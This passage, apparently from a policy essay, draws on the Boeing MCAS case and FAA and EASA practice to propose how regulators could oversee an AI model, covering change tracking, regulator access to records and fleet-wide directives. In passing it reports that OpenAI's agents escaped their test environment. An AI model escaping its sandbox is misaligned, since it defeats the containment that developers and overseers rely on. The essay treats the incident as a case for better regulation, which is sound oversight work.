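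The MCAS case suggests a simpler kind of tracing for M, in which the developer tracks the assumptions behind each safety decision. Suppose M's biology team approves it at the March computing limit, and another team later raises the limit tenfold to improve M's programming. The developer should have a list showing that the biology decision depended on the old limit, so that the biology team has to approve the new one. Without this list, each team would see only its own part of the change, as the groups inside the FAA did.

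If a regulator had the power to classify changes, developers could no longer decide alone which ones are material. The FAA had that power and still missed the importance of MCAS, partly because Boeing staff withheld information and FAA staff didn't share what they knew. An AI regulator would therefore need access to the developer's test results and internal change records. It would also need someone responsible for considering the model as a whole.

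Directives may be the easiest part for an AI regulator to copy. EASA invites reports of similar failures in products that a directive doesn't cover, and an AI regulator could also look for shared faults. After OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July, for example, a regulator could have ordered every developer using similar software to check for the same vulnerability. But interim measures can be too weak. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA relied on pilots to manage a fault that, by its own analysis, would probably cause more crashes.

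If M runs only on its developer's servers, the developer could carry out such an order within hours, far faster than airlines can repair a fleet. But the order couldn't reach downloaded copies of the weights, because nobody has a register of who holds them like the one aviation authorities keep of aircraft owners.
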